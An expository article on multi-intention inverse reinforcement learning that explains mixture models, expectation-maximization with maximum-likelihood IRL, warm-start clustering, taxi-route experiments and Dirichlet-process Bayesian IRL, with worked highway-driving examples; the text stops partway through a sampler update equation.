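# Clustering demonstrators by intention in multiple-reward inverse reinforcement learning

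## Inferring rewards from the behaviour of more than one person

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means working out what someone is trying to achieve from a record of what they did. Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that scores each situation and action, and searches for behaviour that collects a high score. IRL instead starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) lists two applications of IRL, inferring taxi drivers' route preferences from GPS traces and estimating patients' preferences about the timing of liver transplants.

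Most IRL methods assume that a single reward function produced all the behaviour, but records often come from many people who want different things. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, proposed sorting unlabelled records into groups and inferring a reward for each. The problem is now called multi-intention IRL, as in Mone and Oliehoek's *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). An "intention" in this literature is the reward function assumed to have produced a record. It may not match what the person values, and how much that matters depends on the purpose. A reward used to understand people must match their real preferences, but one used only to imitate behaviour need not, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement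 Learning*.

### A driver on a three-lane road

The setting is a Markov decision process without its rewards. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

Choi and Kim's simulated highway is a useful running example. A car drives on a three-lane road among slower cars that never change lane. The state consists of the car's lane, its speed and the positions of the other cars. The driver can move one lane left or right and travel at speed 2 or speed 3. T gives the probability of each next state. A lane change fails with probability 0.2 at speed 2 and 0.4 at speed 3, so it is harder to avoid the other cars at the higher speed.

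A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s. A demonstration ξ is a recorded sequence of states and actions, (s₀, a₀), (s₁, a₁) and so on, and for the highway that means one recorded drive. The reward is usually a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of the state and action:

r_θ(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s, a)

The highway has six binary features, one for a collision, three for the lane and two for the speed. A hurried driver would have a large positive weight on speed 3, and a careful driver a large negative weight on collisions. The features are known, but the weights θ must be inferred.

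Drivers care about an action's later consequences as well as its immediate reward. The discounted return of a drive is r(s₀, a₀) + γr(s₁, a₁) + γ²r(s₂, a₂) + …, with γ between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

### From a reward to a likelihood

For any candidate θ, let Q_θ(s, a) be the return that the driver can expect after taking action a in state s. A perfect driver would always take the action with the highest Q. Real drivers do not, and a method that assumed perfection would have to reject a candidate reward at the first slip. The usual remedy is the noisy-choice model, which makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(βQ):

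π_θ(a|s) = exp(βQ_θ(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(βQ_θ(s, a′))

Here β is the choice sharpness. At β = 0 the driver picks an action at random, and as β grows the probability of the best action approaches 1. Choi and Kim assume that the driver's later choices are the best possible, while Babeş-Vroman and colleagues assume that they are noisy, but the formula has the same form in both methods.

Suppose β = 0.5, the value that Babeş-Vroman and colleagues used, and a driver can take a gap in traffic either fast or slow. Under a hurried reward, Q is 6 for fast and 2 for slow, so the formula gives fast a probability of 0.88. Under a careful reward, Q is 1 for fast and 3 for slow, and the probability of fast is 0.27. If she takes three such gaps fast, the likelihood of the demonstration is the product of the three choice probabilities. This is 0.68 under the hurried reward and 0.02 under the careful one, a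 ratio of about 35 to 1. If she had taken one of the three gaps slowly, the ratio would be less than 2 to 1.

The likelihood of a demonstration is the product of π_θ(a|s) and the transition probabilities over all its state–action pairs. The transition probabilities are the same for every θ, so they can be ignored when comparing values of θ. Fitting a reward means adjusting θ until the recorded choices are as probable as possible.

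### Why behaviour never fixes a reward uniquely

Even unlimited data would not determine a unique reward, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. When choices are noisy, the multiplication does affect behaviour, because larger differences in Q make a driver more decisive, but changing β can cancel the effect. For example, if θ doubles, every Q doubles, and halving β restores the original choice probabilities. A method can therefore estimate only the product of β and θ. In practice, the analyst fixes β, and the scale of the estimated weights then reflects how decisive the driver is.

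Adding a constant k to the reward at every step also has no effect on the predicted behaviour. If the task never ends, it raises every Q by k/(1 − γ), and the formula depends only on differences between actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat scale and constants as unproblematic because neither changes anyone's order of preference. That is reasonable for one person, but less so when averaging several people's rewards, because rewards with larger scales then count for more.

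Potential-based shaping is a subtler way to disguise a reward. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′, where Φ can be any function of the state. The driver's behaviour does not change, because the added terms cancel over any future she might choose. If Φ is 5 in the left lane and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9, she gains 4.5 for entering the left lane, loses 0.5 for each step she stays there and loses 5 on leaving. If she enters and leaves at once, the loss on leaving is discounted to 4.5, which cancels the gain. If she enters and stays for ever, the discounted losses also add up to 4.5. Yet someone reading this reward would conclude that she loves moving left and dislikes being there.

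*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), by Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, proves that when β is known, noisy choices determine the reward up to shaping and one further change, which shifts reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. This further change is impossible for rewards that depend only on state and action, like those above. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Rolland, Viano and colleagues, shows that observing one expert leaves one number per state undetermined.

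Two things narrow the set of rewards that could explain the same behaviour. The first is a short list of features, which rules out many alternatives. The six highway features, for example, include no term for entering a lane, so they cannot express the alternative reward described above. However, a concern missing from the list, such as fuel, has to show up as a weight on another feature. The second is observing people who share a reward but act in different environments or have different discount factors. Rolland and colleagues give an exact condition under which two such experts determine the reward up to a constant. But their result assumes that the experts share a reward, which is uncertain when the records come from a mixed group.

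Skalse and Abate show that, under noisy choice, the remaining ambiguity is harmless as long as the inferred reward is used only in the environment it came from. This guarantee no longer holds if the transition function T or the discount factor γ changes. They also find that assuming the wrong β leaves the ranking of all policies intact, but that even a slightly wrong γ or T can produce very large errors. The distance between two people's weight vectors is therefore a poor measure of how much their aims differ.

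### One reward for everybody, and two ways out

A method assumes a single reward when it multiplies the likelihoods of all the demonstrations together with the same θ in each. Suppose half the drivers are hurried and half careful, as above. Overall they take 57% of the gaps fast, so a pooled fit describes a driver who is close to indifferent, with a difference in Q of 0.6 in favour of going fast. This matches neither the hurried drivers, who have a difference of 4 in favour of going fast, nor the careful ones, who have a difference of 2 against it.

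One option is to infer a separate reward from each demonstration, but Choi and Kim object that a single demonstration may hold too little data. In the three-gap drive, for example, if all three choices were fast, the likelihood keeps rising as the weight on speed grows, so the estimated weight grows without bound. A shared prior over the rewards helps. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) traces that approach to Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf in 2011, but Choi and Kim note that it does not group demonstrations that share a reward.

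The other escape is a finite mixture. Assume K reward functions with weights θ₁ to θ_K, and let ρ_k be the share of demonstrations that come from the kth, so that the shares add up to 1. Nobody knows which reward produced which demonstration, so the likelihood of each one is an average over the possibilities:

L = Π_i Σ_k ρ_k Π_(s,a)∈ξ_i π_θk(a|s)

The outer product is over demonstrations, the sum is over clusters, and the inner product is over the choices in one demonstration. The sum is awkward to maximise directly, so the standard method is expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating cluster memberships and refitting the rewards.

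With equal shares, the mixture of hurried and careful drivers gives an all-fast drive a probability of 0.35, compared with 0.19 for the pooled fit. For an all-slow drive, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.08. The mixture fits better because choices within a drive are correlated, so someone who took the last gap fast will probably take the next one fast. The formula assumes that a driver keeps one reward from start to finish. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) criticises the 2011 method for this assumption, since people may switch aims partway through.

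### Four reasons for acting differently

Adding a cluster will improve the mixture's fit whenever something makes a person's choices consistent with one another. Differences in skill, style and circumstances can do this as well as differences in aims, and the mixture can represent all of them only through the weights θ_k.

The method groups demonstrations by the demonstrator's aim, so one person's demonstrations can fall into different clusters. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues give the example of a driver who wants to reach the store safely one day and is rushing to a meeting on another. This driver has a different reward function on each day.

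Demonstrators can differ in skill both in their sharpness β, which is how reliably they choose the better action, and in their systematic errors. Two drivers with the same careful aims might have β = 0.5 and β = 1.5. Where going slowly is better by 2, they go slowly with probability 0.73 and 0.95 respectively. A method that fixes β at 0.5 for everyone can fit the steadier driver only by tripling her weights, and may well report two intentions where there is one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) instead assumes that everyone shares the true weights θ, and that demonstrator i acts on θ + ε_i with a personal sharpness β_i, where ε_i is a personal misjudgement. Only the product β_i(θ + ε_i) affects behaviour, so the model has to assume, rather than infer, that ε_i is a mistake about a shared goal and not part of a personal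 one. The method also needs to know who supplied each demonstration.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that the difficulty is general. If nothing is known about how a person plans, their behaviour cannot be split uniquely into a reward and a way of pursuing it. A careful driver acts exactly like someone who wants to crash but always chooses the worst action for that goal, and a preference for simple explanations does not rule out the second description. IRL methods avoid this problem by assuming the noisy-choice model. That assumption is reasonable, but it makes a driver who regularly misjudges gaps appear to like close calls.

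Style is a difference in how people pursue a goal they share. *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* (2020), by Chen, Paleja and colleagues, uses the example of tennis players, who all want to win, though some serve and volley while others counter-punch. Chen and colleagues also cite a finding that airline pilots flying the same prescribed plan differed so much that it was more practical to learn from one flight and discard the rest. The paper gives each strategy the reward R₀ + α_iR_i, a common task reward plus a weighted strategy reward, and penalises strategies for straying far from the common part. An ordinary mixture would return only the sum of the two parts for each cluster, without separating the shared goal from the way of pursuing it.

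Circumstances are the constraints and surroundings a person acts in. A driver who never enters the left lane may dislike it, or may be towing a trailer that the law bars from it. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) add a set of forbidden states, common to everyone, to the mixture likelihood and infer it along with the rewards. They tested the method on a small grid with 20 shuffled demonstrations, ten from a simulated traveller who preferred grass and ten from one who preferred rocks. It correctly marked the water as forbidden, but also marked some ordinary squares that neither traveller had visited, because avoiding a square and having no reason to go there can produce the same demonstrations. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method by Qiao and colleagues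 that instead lets constraints differ between people and sorts mixed demonstrations by the constraints the demonstrators respect. The same demonstrations could fit either assumption. Circumstances are probably the most dangerous of the four to overlook, because Skalse and Abate showed that small errors about the environment can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

### Measuring success

When researchers generate the demonstrations themselves, they know the true rewards and groups and can score a method against them. The expected value difference, as Choi and Kim define it, is

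EVD = |V*(r_A) − V^π(r_A)|

where r_A is the demonstrator's true reward, V* the return of the best policy for it, and π the policy that is best for the inferred reward. If a hurried driver's best policy would earn her 40 and the policy built from the inferred reward earns her 34, the EVD is 6. Lower is better. The measure compares policies, so rescaling or shaping the inferred reward does not affect it. Doubling the true reward does double it, however, which makes values from different experiments hard to compare.

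Normalized mutual information (NMI) scores the grouping itself by comparing the grouping B that a method found with the true grouping A. It uses entropy, H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k, where p_k is the fraction of demonstrations in group k. The mutual information of A and B is H(A) + H(B) − H(A, B), where H(A, B) is the joint entropy of the two labels. One common normalization divides this by the average of H(A) and H(B), which gives a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the groupings coincide.

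NMI has a known bias towards groupings with many clusters. For example, putting each of 20 drives, ten hurried and ten careful, into its own cluster scores 0.38, even though this grouping gives no information about which drives belong together. Dividing by the larger of the two entropies, another option that *Resampled Mutual Information for Clustering and Community Detection* (2024) mentions, gives 0.23, and dividing by the smaller gives a perfect 1. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, found that such biases can change which algorithm looks best. This caution applies directly to comparisons between methods that use different numbers of clusters.

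## Sorting driving styles with expectation-maximization

Fitting a mixture of hurried and careful drivers requires grouping the drives and inferring a reward for each group. Either task would be easy if the other were done, since ordinary IRL could infer the rewards from grouped drives, and known rewards would make it possible to work out which group each drive probably came from. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues alternated between the two tasks. This required an IRL method that could fit a reward to demonstrations of unequal weight, so they proposed maximum-likelihood IRL (MLIRL).

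### Fitting one reward by maximum likelihood

MLIRL begins with random weights θ and improves them in small steps. Each step starts by working out how a driver with the current weights would behave. The expected return of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever state follows:

Q_θ(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) V_θ(s′)

V_θ(s) = Σ_a π_θ(a|s) Q_θ(s, a)

MLIRL computes V as the average of the Qs available in the state, weighted by the probability that the noisy-choice model gives each action. For the hurried driver at the gap, whose Qs are 6 and 2, V is 5.5, whereas for a perfect driver it would be the highest Q, 6. The average changes smoothly with θ, which gives the method the slope it needs to follow, while the maximum has a kink wherever the best action switches. Because Q and V depend on each other, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues computed them by applying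 the two equations 100 times.

The next part of the step scores the weights by the log-likelihood of the recorded choices:

ℓ(θ) = Σ_i w_i Σ_(s,a)∈ξ_i log π_θ(a|s)

Here w_i is the amount that demonstration i counts, which is 1 for every demonstration in ordinary IRL. Finally, θ moves a short distance in the direction that raises ℓ fastest. A single recorded choice contributes this to the direction:

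β[∇Q_θ(s, a) − Σ_a′ π_θ(a′|s) ∇Q_θ(s, a′)]

The symbol ∇Q is the slope of Q with respect to each weight. In *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis that extends the 2011 paper, Vroman (2014) obtains these slopes by differentiating the planning equations at every repetition. The bracket compares the action the driver took with the average of the actions the model expected. If going fast collects more of the speed feature than average, each fast choice raises the weight on speed and each slow choice lowers it. In the gaps example, these changes cancel when the model predicts fast choices as often as the drivers made them, so the pooled fit settled at 57%.

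Babeş-Vroman and colleagues illustrated MLIRL with one path across a 5 × 5 grid that avoided puddles on the way from a start square to a goal. The method gave the goal the highest reward and puddles a lower reward than dry ground, and under this reward the path had a probability of 0.17. Even with a single path as evidence, maximum likelihood selects a dislike of puddles as the explanation because it makes that path more probable than indifference would. The walker might still have been indifferent to puddles and taken one of many equally short routes.

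They also compared MLIRL with six other methods on a 16 × 16 grid where all the demonstrations came from one simulated expert. With 30 or more demonstrations, MLIRL earned the highest reward. When Vroman repeated the comparison, a method called policy matching did as well as MLIRL.

### Whether the planning step settles

Planning with the maximum always converges, because each repetition shrinks the gap between any two candidate tables of Q values by at least the factor γ. Planning with the weighted average, known as the Boltzmann operator, has no such guarantee. In 2011, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues called its convergence over unlimited repetitions an open question.

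*An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi and Littman, 2016) gives a counterexample with two states, a discount factor of 0.98 and β = 16.55, in which two different sets of Q values both satisfy the planning equations. Planning also failed to settle within 1,000 repetitions on eight of 200 randomly generated problems, and three of the 200 had more than one solution. The paper proposes a different smooth average, mellowmax, which always has a single solution, and lists MLIRL, which Littman co-developed in the 2011 paper, among the methods that might benefit from it.

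It is hard to say how much this matters for the 2011 experiments. Song, Parr and Carin proved in *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) that even when the values never settle, they stay within a fixed distance of the optimal ones. The bound is useful for large β but not for the β of 0.5 that Babeş-Vroman and colleagues used. With three actions, γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, no Q-value can exceed 10, but the bound at that β allows an error of about 136.

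Differentiating the Boltzmann operator shows that the updates shrink differences in the usual way as long as β times the spread of Q values within each state is at most 1. The hurried driver's Q values differ by 4, so the product is 2, and the guarantee does not cover even this mild example. Stopping after 100 repetitions from a fixed starting point always produces a definite likelihood and slope, but the inferred weights may depend on where the analyst stopped.

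### Alternating between groups and rewards

Suppose someone had labelled every demonstration with its cluster. The log-likelihood would then be a plain sum, with one term for the share of the cluster and one for the choices in the demonstration. Without labels, expectation-maximization (EM) replaces each label by a set of probabilities, the responsibilities. The E-step computes them by Bayes' rule from the current shares and rewards:

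z_ik = ρ_k P(ξ_i|θ_k) / Σ_j ρ_j P(ξ_i|θ_j)

P(ξ_i|θ_k) is the product of the choice probabilities in demonstration i under reward k. The M-step holds these responsibilities fixed and maximises the sum that the labels would have given, averaged over the possible labels:

Σ_i Σ_k z_ik log ρ_k + Σ_i Σ_k z_ik log P(ξ_i|θ_k)

The shares appear only in the left-hand part and the rewards only in the right-hand part, so the two can be maximised separately. The best shares are the average responsibilities, ρ_k = Σ_i z_ik / N, where N is the number of demonstrations. Each reward θ_k has its own sum, Σ_i z_ik Σ log π_θk(a|s), which is the log-likelihood that MLIRL maximises with the responsibility z_ik in place of the weight w_i. Refitting a cluster's reward is therefore ordinary IRL on all the demonstrations, each weighted by the probability that it belongs to the cluster.

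An inequality explains why the alternation makes progress. For any responsibilities that add up to 1,

log Σ_k ρ_k P(ξ_i|θ_k) ≥ Σ_k z_ik log[ρ_k P(ξ_i|θ_k) / z_ik]

The left side is the log-likelihood of demonstration i under the mixture. The E-step chooses the z that make the two sides equal. The M-step then raises the right side, summed over the demonstrations. The total on the left must be at least as high, so a full round never lowers the likelihood of the data. This holds even if the M-step only improves the rewards without finding the best ones.

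Later researchers have kept this scheme and changed the method inside the M-step. MLIRL sweeps through a list of discrete states, which becomes impractical with many states or continuous ones, as in the logs of tutoring software. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* therefore fits a policy to each cluster without estimating a reward. *Deep multi-intentional inverse reinforcement learning for cognitive multi-function radar inverse cognition* (2024) computes the reward with a neural network instead of a weighted sum, to sort signals from a radar that switches between tasks.

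### An E-step by hand

Suppose two clusters have equal shares and a drive contains three recorded choices. The choices have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 under the first cluster's reward, and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 under the second's. The products are 0.648 and 0.100. The equal shares cancel, so the first cluster's responsibility for the drive is 0.648 / 0.748, or about 0.87. If the first cluster's share were only 0.2, its responsibility for the same drive would be about 0.62.

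In the M-step, MLIRL weights this drive by 0.87 when it refits the first reward and by 0.13 when it refits the second. If there are three other drives, with responsibilities of 0.95, 0.20 and 0.10 for the first cluster, that cluster's new share is the average of the four responsibilities, 0.53.

Responsibilities tend to be close to 0 or 1 when demonstrations are long. Suppose a drive has 30 recorded choices, each with probability 0.6 under one reward and 0.5 under the other. Each choice alone is weak evidence about the driver's reward, but the ratio of the two products of probabilities is 1.2 to the power of 30, or about 237 to 1, and the first reward's responsibility for the drive is 0.996. With 60 choices, the ratio is about 56,000 to 1.

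This near-certainty depends on two assumptions. The first is that one of the K rewards produced the drive. Because the responsibilities must add up to 1, a driver who resembles neither cluster is still assigned almost entirely to the one that fits slightly better. The second is that the gap between 0.6 and 0.5 comes from a difference between the rewards. It might instead come from a wrong value of β or a missing feature, and it would build up in the same way.

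The other assumption is that each recorded choice is independent evidence once the reward is known. A driver who stays in the left lane for half a minute has arguably made one decision, though the record may show it as 30 choices. If the 30 choices amount to five decisions, the ratio falls to 2.5 to 1 and the responsibility to 0.71. The recording equipment's sampling rate can therefore determine how certain the cluster assignments appear.

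*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* avoids this build-up by computing responsibilities separately for each step. A network uses the situation at that step to set a prior weight for each intention, and the E-step combines this weight with the probability of the action taken under that intention. Assigning whole drives or people to groups would then need another rule for combining the responsibilities across steps.

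### Two walkers and some puddles

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues first tried EM on the puddle grid, with 12 demonstrations from two imagined experts. Five came from an expert who always avoided the puddles and seven from one who ignored them. They ran the algorithm for ten iterations with K = 5 clusters.

The algorithm returned two distinct policies and three copies. The researchers matched the clusters to the experts by hand and reported that all 12 demonstrations were assigned appropriately, with clear cases going to the right expert's cluster and ambiguous ones spread over several clusters. After the first round, one path from the expert who ignored puddles had a 0.3 probability of belonging to the other expert. This is sensible, since someone who ignores puddles will sometimes miss them by chance.

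The three copies show that too large a K can be harmless when the experts differ sharply and the demonstrations fit the model. But a reader of the output still has to notice that several clusters are the same and add up their shares. That was easy with two experts the researchers had designed themselves.

### Four styles on a simulated highway

The main experiment used a different highway from Choi and Kim's. The car moves at constant speed on three lanes with an off-road strip on either side, and the driver can only steer left, steer right or stay. The features are speed, collisions and off-road visits, together with the negation of each. There were four styles of driving:

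| Style | Other cars | Off-road strip |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Avoids them | Avoids it |
| Student | Avoids them | Does not mind it |
| Demolition | Hits every one | Avoids it |
| Nasty | Hits every one | Does not mind it |

The drives lasted between ten seconds and two minutes, and EM sorted them into K = 6 clusters over ten rounds. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues then gave the program a new drive in the Student style. The E-step formula gave the probability that the drive came from each cluster, and the program drove according to a combination of the clusters' rewards, weighted by those probabilities. They scored its driving by the Student's reward. EM did better than both a single reward fitted to all the drives and a learner that used only the new drive.

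The 2011 paper shows these results as plots. Vroman's thesis gives numbers for a rerun with K = 5 and 12 drives of 60 steps, three in each style. The numbers are expected value differences for the Student, where lower is better, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EM with MLIRL | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| EM with maximum causal entropy IRL | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| EM with LPAL | 1.37 | 0.19 |
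| Pooled fit | 1.45 | not given |
| EM with projection | 1.50 | 0.57 |
| EM with policy gradient | 1.71 | 0.02 |
| EM with LPIRL | 1.78 | 0.00 |
| EM with MWAL | 1.78 | 0.01 |

Clustering with MLIRL removed more than three quarters of the loss from pooling, but four of the seven versions of EM did worse than no clustering. The two that did well both maximise a likelihood. Projection is designed to match the demonstrator's feature totals, while LPAL and MWAL search for behaviour that would outperform the demonstrator. A method with another objective can lower the likelihood in the M-step, in which case the argument that EM always makes progress no longer applies. The gain therefore came from combining clustering with a suitable IRL method.

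The choice of styles also favoured clustering. Half of the drives aimed at other cars and half avoided them, so pooling them combined opposite preferences about the feature that mattered most. Real drivers differ far less, so clustering would probably have a smaller advantage over pooling. Both versions of the experiment tested only the Student, and neither reported how well the clusters matched the four styles.

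More important for the use of these methods on populations, one human subject produced all the drives by acting out each style in turn. EM grouped demonstrations rather than people, and a correct grouping of people would have had only one group. Using one actor also removed most of the differences in skill that four real drivers would have, so the experiment could not test whether EM confuses skill with aim. And since the Student's reward was the researchers' own description of the role, the scores measure how well the program satisfied that description, not what the driver wanted.

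Grouping people would require a record of who supplied each drive. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) point out in *LiMIIRL* that the 2011 problem does not identify agents, whereas the 2020 method Σ-GIRL uses the identity of the agent behind each demonstration to cluster the agents. EM could be adapted to group people by multiplying the likelihoods of each person's drives before computing the responsibility. This would place each person in one cluster, even someone whose aims change between drives.

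### Random starts and a warmer one

EM needs initial rewards that differ between clusters. If they were all the same, every demonstration would fit every cluster equally well, each refit would reproduce the pooled fit, and the clusters would never separate. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues therefore started from random values. Because a round of EM never lowers the likelihood, it may stop at a local optimum, where no small change improves the fit but a quite different grouping would. Vroman acknowledges this but adds that the method generally worked well when the data were representative of each cluster.

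Long demonstrations probably make the problem worse. If a poor initialization gives the wrong cluster a responsibility of 0.996 for a drive, the drive has almost no influence on the right cluster's reward. That reward is then unlikely to change to fit the drive, so the early mistake tends to persist.

LiMIIRL, short for Lightweight Multiple-Intent IRL, replaces the random start with a quick grouping of the demonstrations. It adds up the discounted features of each demonstration, which reduces a drive to a short list of totals, such as those for speed and collisions. It then runs a standard clustering algorithm, usually k-means, on these lists. The sizes of the resulting groups give the initial shares. For the initial rewards, it either uses each group's average feature totals as the weights or fits a reward to each group by IRL. EM then proceeds as usual.

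Snoswell and colleagues prove a result about the version that uses average totals. It applies to maximum-entropy IRL, a model in which the probability of a whole demonstration grows exponentially with its total reward. The theorem assumes that the typical demonstrations of each expert lie close together in feature space and well apart from those of other experts, and that at most a fraction δ of each preliminary group does not belong there. The next E-step then changes the responsibilities of a demonstration, on average, by no more than

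ε = 2δ + (1 − δ) · 2(K − 1) / (B + K − 1)

where B grows exponentially with the separation between the groups. The largest possible change is 2. With three clusters, δ = 0.05 and B = 100, ε is about 0.14.

Snoswell and colleagues describe such a start as near-optimal, but the theorem shows only that EM has little left to change when ε is small. The rewards could still be far from the true ones, and a better grouping could exist. The result depends largely on the assumption that the preliminary groups are mostly right.

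Their experiments give better evidence. They used a grid called ElementWorld, where travellers cross from bottom to top and each prefers one kind of terrain. Each test had three kinds of traveller and 100 demonstrations, and they repeated it on 100 random maps. They measured grouping error with a measure related to NMI that corrects for chance and equals 0 for perfect agreement. To measure reward error, they paired inferred rewards with true ones as favourably as possible and averaged the expected value differences. Lower is better in every column.

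| Start | Rounds of EM | Seconds | Negative log-likelihood | Grouping error | Reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.2 | 137 | 20.05 | 0.13 | 6.75 |
| LiMIIRL, average totals | 5.1 | 22 | 19.76 | 0.04 | 4.49 |
| LiMIIRL, fitted rewards | 3.4 | 33 | 19.65 | 0.03 | 3.70 |
| True groups supplied | – | – | 19.65 | 0.04 | 3.65 |

With either warm start, EM grouped the travellers about as well as it would have if given the true groups. The warm starts clearly improved grouping over random starts, but the 95% intervals for reward error overlap slightly.

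The likelihood column is more troubling, because likelihood barely differs between good and bad groupings. A common way to avoid poor local optima is to run EM from many random starts and keep the run with the highest likelihood. If the likelihoods are nearly equal, this method may pick a bad grouping. On real data, the analyst can't measure the grouping error and usually has only the likelihood to go on.

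### Taxi routes in Porto

Snoswell and colleagues also applied LiMIIRL to GPS records of taxis in Porto, Portugal, from 2013 and 2014. They matched the routes to a map of 292,604 road segments and described each segment by 24 features covering road type, number of lanes and part of the city. A preliminary clustering of the feature totals suggested about three groups. They fitted the mixture to 1,000 routes at a time and tested it on 8,000 others.

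EM took 68 minutes on average when it started from fitted rewards and 198 minutes from a random start, but the faster runs predicted the test routes no better. Starting from average totals took 243 minutes. Snoswell and colleagues attribute this slowdown to the taxi data violating the assumption that the groups are well separated. The theorem covers only the version of LiMIIRL that starts from average totals, so it doesn't support the version that was faster on the taxi data.

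The faster version needed an average of 1.2 rounds of EM, so the final groups must have been close to those that k-means had found from the feature totals before any rewards were inferred. The preliminary groups may have been right, or the routes, which had up to 300 segments, may have produced responsibilities so close to 0 and 1 that EM could not revise them. Telling these explanations apart would require known groups.

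In the resulting mixture, 85% to 90% of the routes reflected a preference for higher speed limits and mostly for the northern and western suburbs. The remaining clusters reflected preferences for other areas or for roads other than highways. Snoswell and colleagues suggest that a large ring road may explain the northern and western preference, which would then partly reflect Porto's road layout. They also note that a passenger may ask for the cheapest or the quickest route. In that case the reward that explains the route is the passenger's, so a cluster of routes does not represent a type of driver.

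### The number of clusters

This still leaves the choice of K. In the 2011 and 2014 experiments, the researchers knew how many styles there were and set K somewhat higher. With K = 3 in the highway experiment, at least two of the four styles would have to share a reward. Snoswell and colleagues varied K in ElementWorld and found the lowest grouping error at the true value of three, but calculating that error requires knowing the true groups.

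For real data they suggest testing on held-out demonstrations, running a preliminary clustering like the one in Porto, or using the Bayesian information criterion. The criterion accepts an extra cluster only if the log-likelihood rises by more than half the number of new parameters times the logarithm of the number of observations. On the highway a new cluster adds seven parameters, six weights and one share. If each of the 720 recorded choices in Vroman's rerun counts as an observation, the log-likelihood would have to rise by about 23, which is an average increase of about 3% in the probability of each choice. A modest difference in skill between drivers could raise it that much, and the criterion would then treat that difference as another intention.

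## Letting the data set the number of reward functions

To choose K with the Bayesian information criterion, an analyst has to run EM once for every candidate value and compare the results. Choi and Kim instead infer the number of clusters along with the grouping and the rewards. Their method, DPM-BIRL, combines Bayesian IRL with a Dirichlet process. Bayesian IRL puts a prior on the reward weights, and the Dirichlet process is a prior over groupings that allows any number of clusters.

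### A seating rule for demonstrations

Statisticians often describe the Dirichlet process as a restaurant where each new customer (here, a demonstration) either joins an occupied table (a cluster) or sits at an empty one. After n demonstrations have been assigned, n_k of them to cluster k, the next one joins cluster k with probability n_k/(n + α) and starts a new cluster with probability α/(n + α), where the analyst chooses the concentration parameter α. If nine driving demonstrations have split into clusters of 6 and 3 and α = 1, the tenth joins the larger cluster with probability 0.6, joins the smaller one with probability 0.3 and starts a new one with probability 0.1.

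The model draws the reward for each new cluster from a prior on the weights. Choi and Kim tried normal and uniform priors for each weight. As in the 2011 method, each whole demonstration belongs to one cluster. Michini and How's *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) instead divides up the individual observations, so that a simple reward can explain each part.

Under the prior, the i-th demonstration starts a new cluster with probability α/(i − 1 + α). Summing these probabilities over all N demonstrations gives the number of clusters expected before looking at any behaviour, which grows roughly as α log N. With α = 1, it is about 3 for 12 demonstrations and 7.5 for 1,000. New intentions are therefore expected to keep appearing as the sample grows, but more and more rarely. This prior suits a population with many rare intentions, but it is wrong for a population with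 exactly three intentions.

The seating rule also favours large clusters. Suppose 98 drives sit in one cluster and two in another, and a new drive resembles the two. The rule favours the large cluster by 49 to 1. If the new drive contains 30 choices like those in the earlier example, the likelihood favours the small cluster by 237 to 1, and the drive joins the small cluster with probability 0.83. With only ten choices, that probability falls to 0.11. The method therefore needs longer records to place members of a minority correctly than to place members of the majority. EM has the same tendency, because it multiplies each likelihood by the cluster's share of the data.

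### Moving demonstrations and rewards

Nine drives can be grouped in 21,147 ways and twelve in more than four million, and each grouping needs its own rewards. DPM-BIRL explores these possibilities with a Metropolis–Hastings sampler, which proposes random changes and accepts them at rates chosen so that, in the long run, it visits each combination of grouping and rewards in proportion to its posterior probability.

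Each round begins with the grouping. The sampler takes a demonstration out of its cluster and uses the seating rule to propose a place for it among the others. If the proposal is a new cluster, the sampler draws a reward for it from the prior. It then accepts the move with probability

min{1, P(ξ|θ_proposed) / P(ξ|θ_current)}

The drive in the E-step example has likelihood 0.648 under one cluster's reward and 0.100 under another's. If the first cluster holds six other drives and the second holds three, the rule proposes moving the drive from the second cluster to the first with probability 0.6, and the sampler always accepts. The rule proposes the reverse move with probability 0.3, and the sampler accepts it 15% of the time. The drive spends about 13 times as long in the first cluster as in the second, which is the size ratio, 2, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, 6.5.

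The round continues with the rewards. For each cluster, the sampler proposes

θ* = θ + (τ²/2)∇log f(θ) + τε

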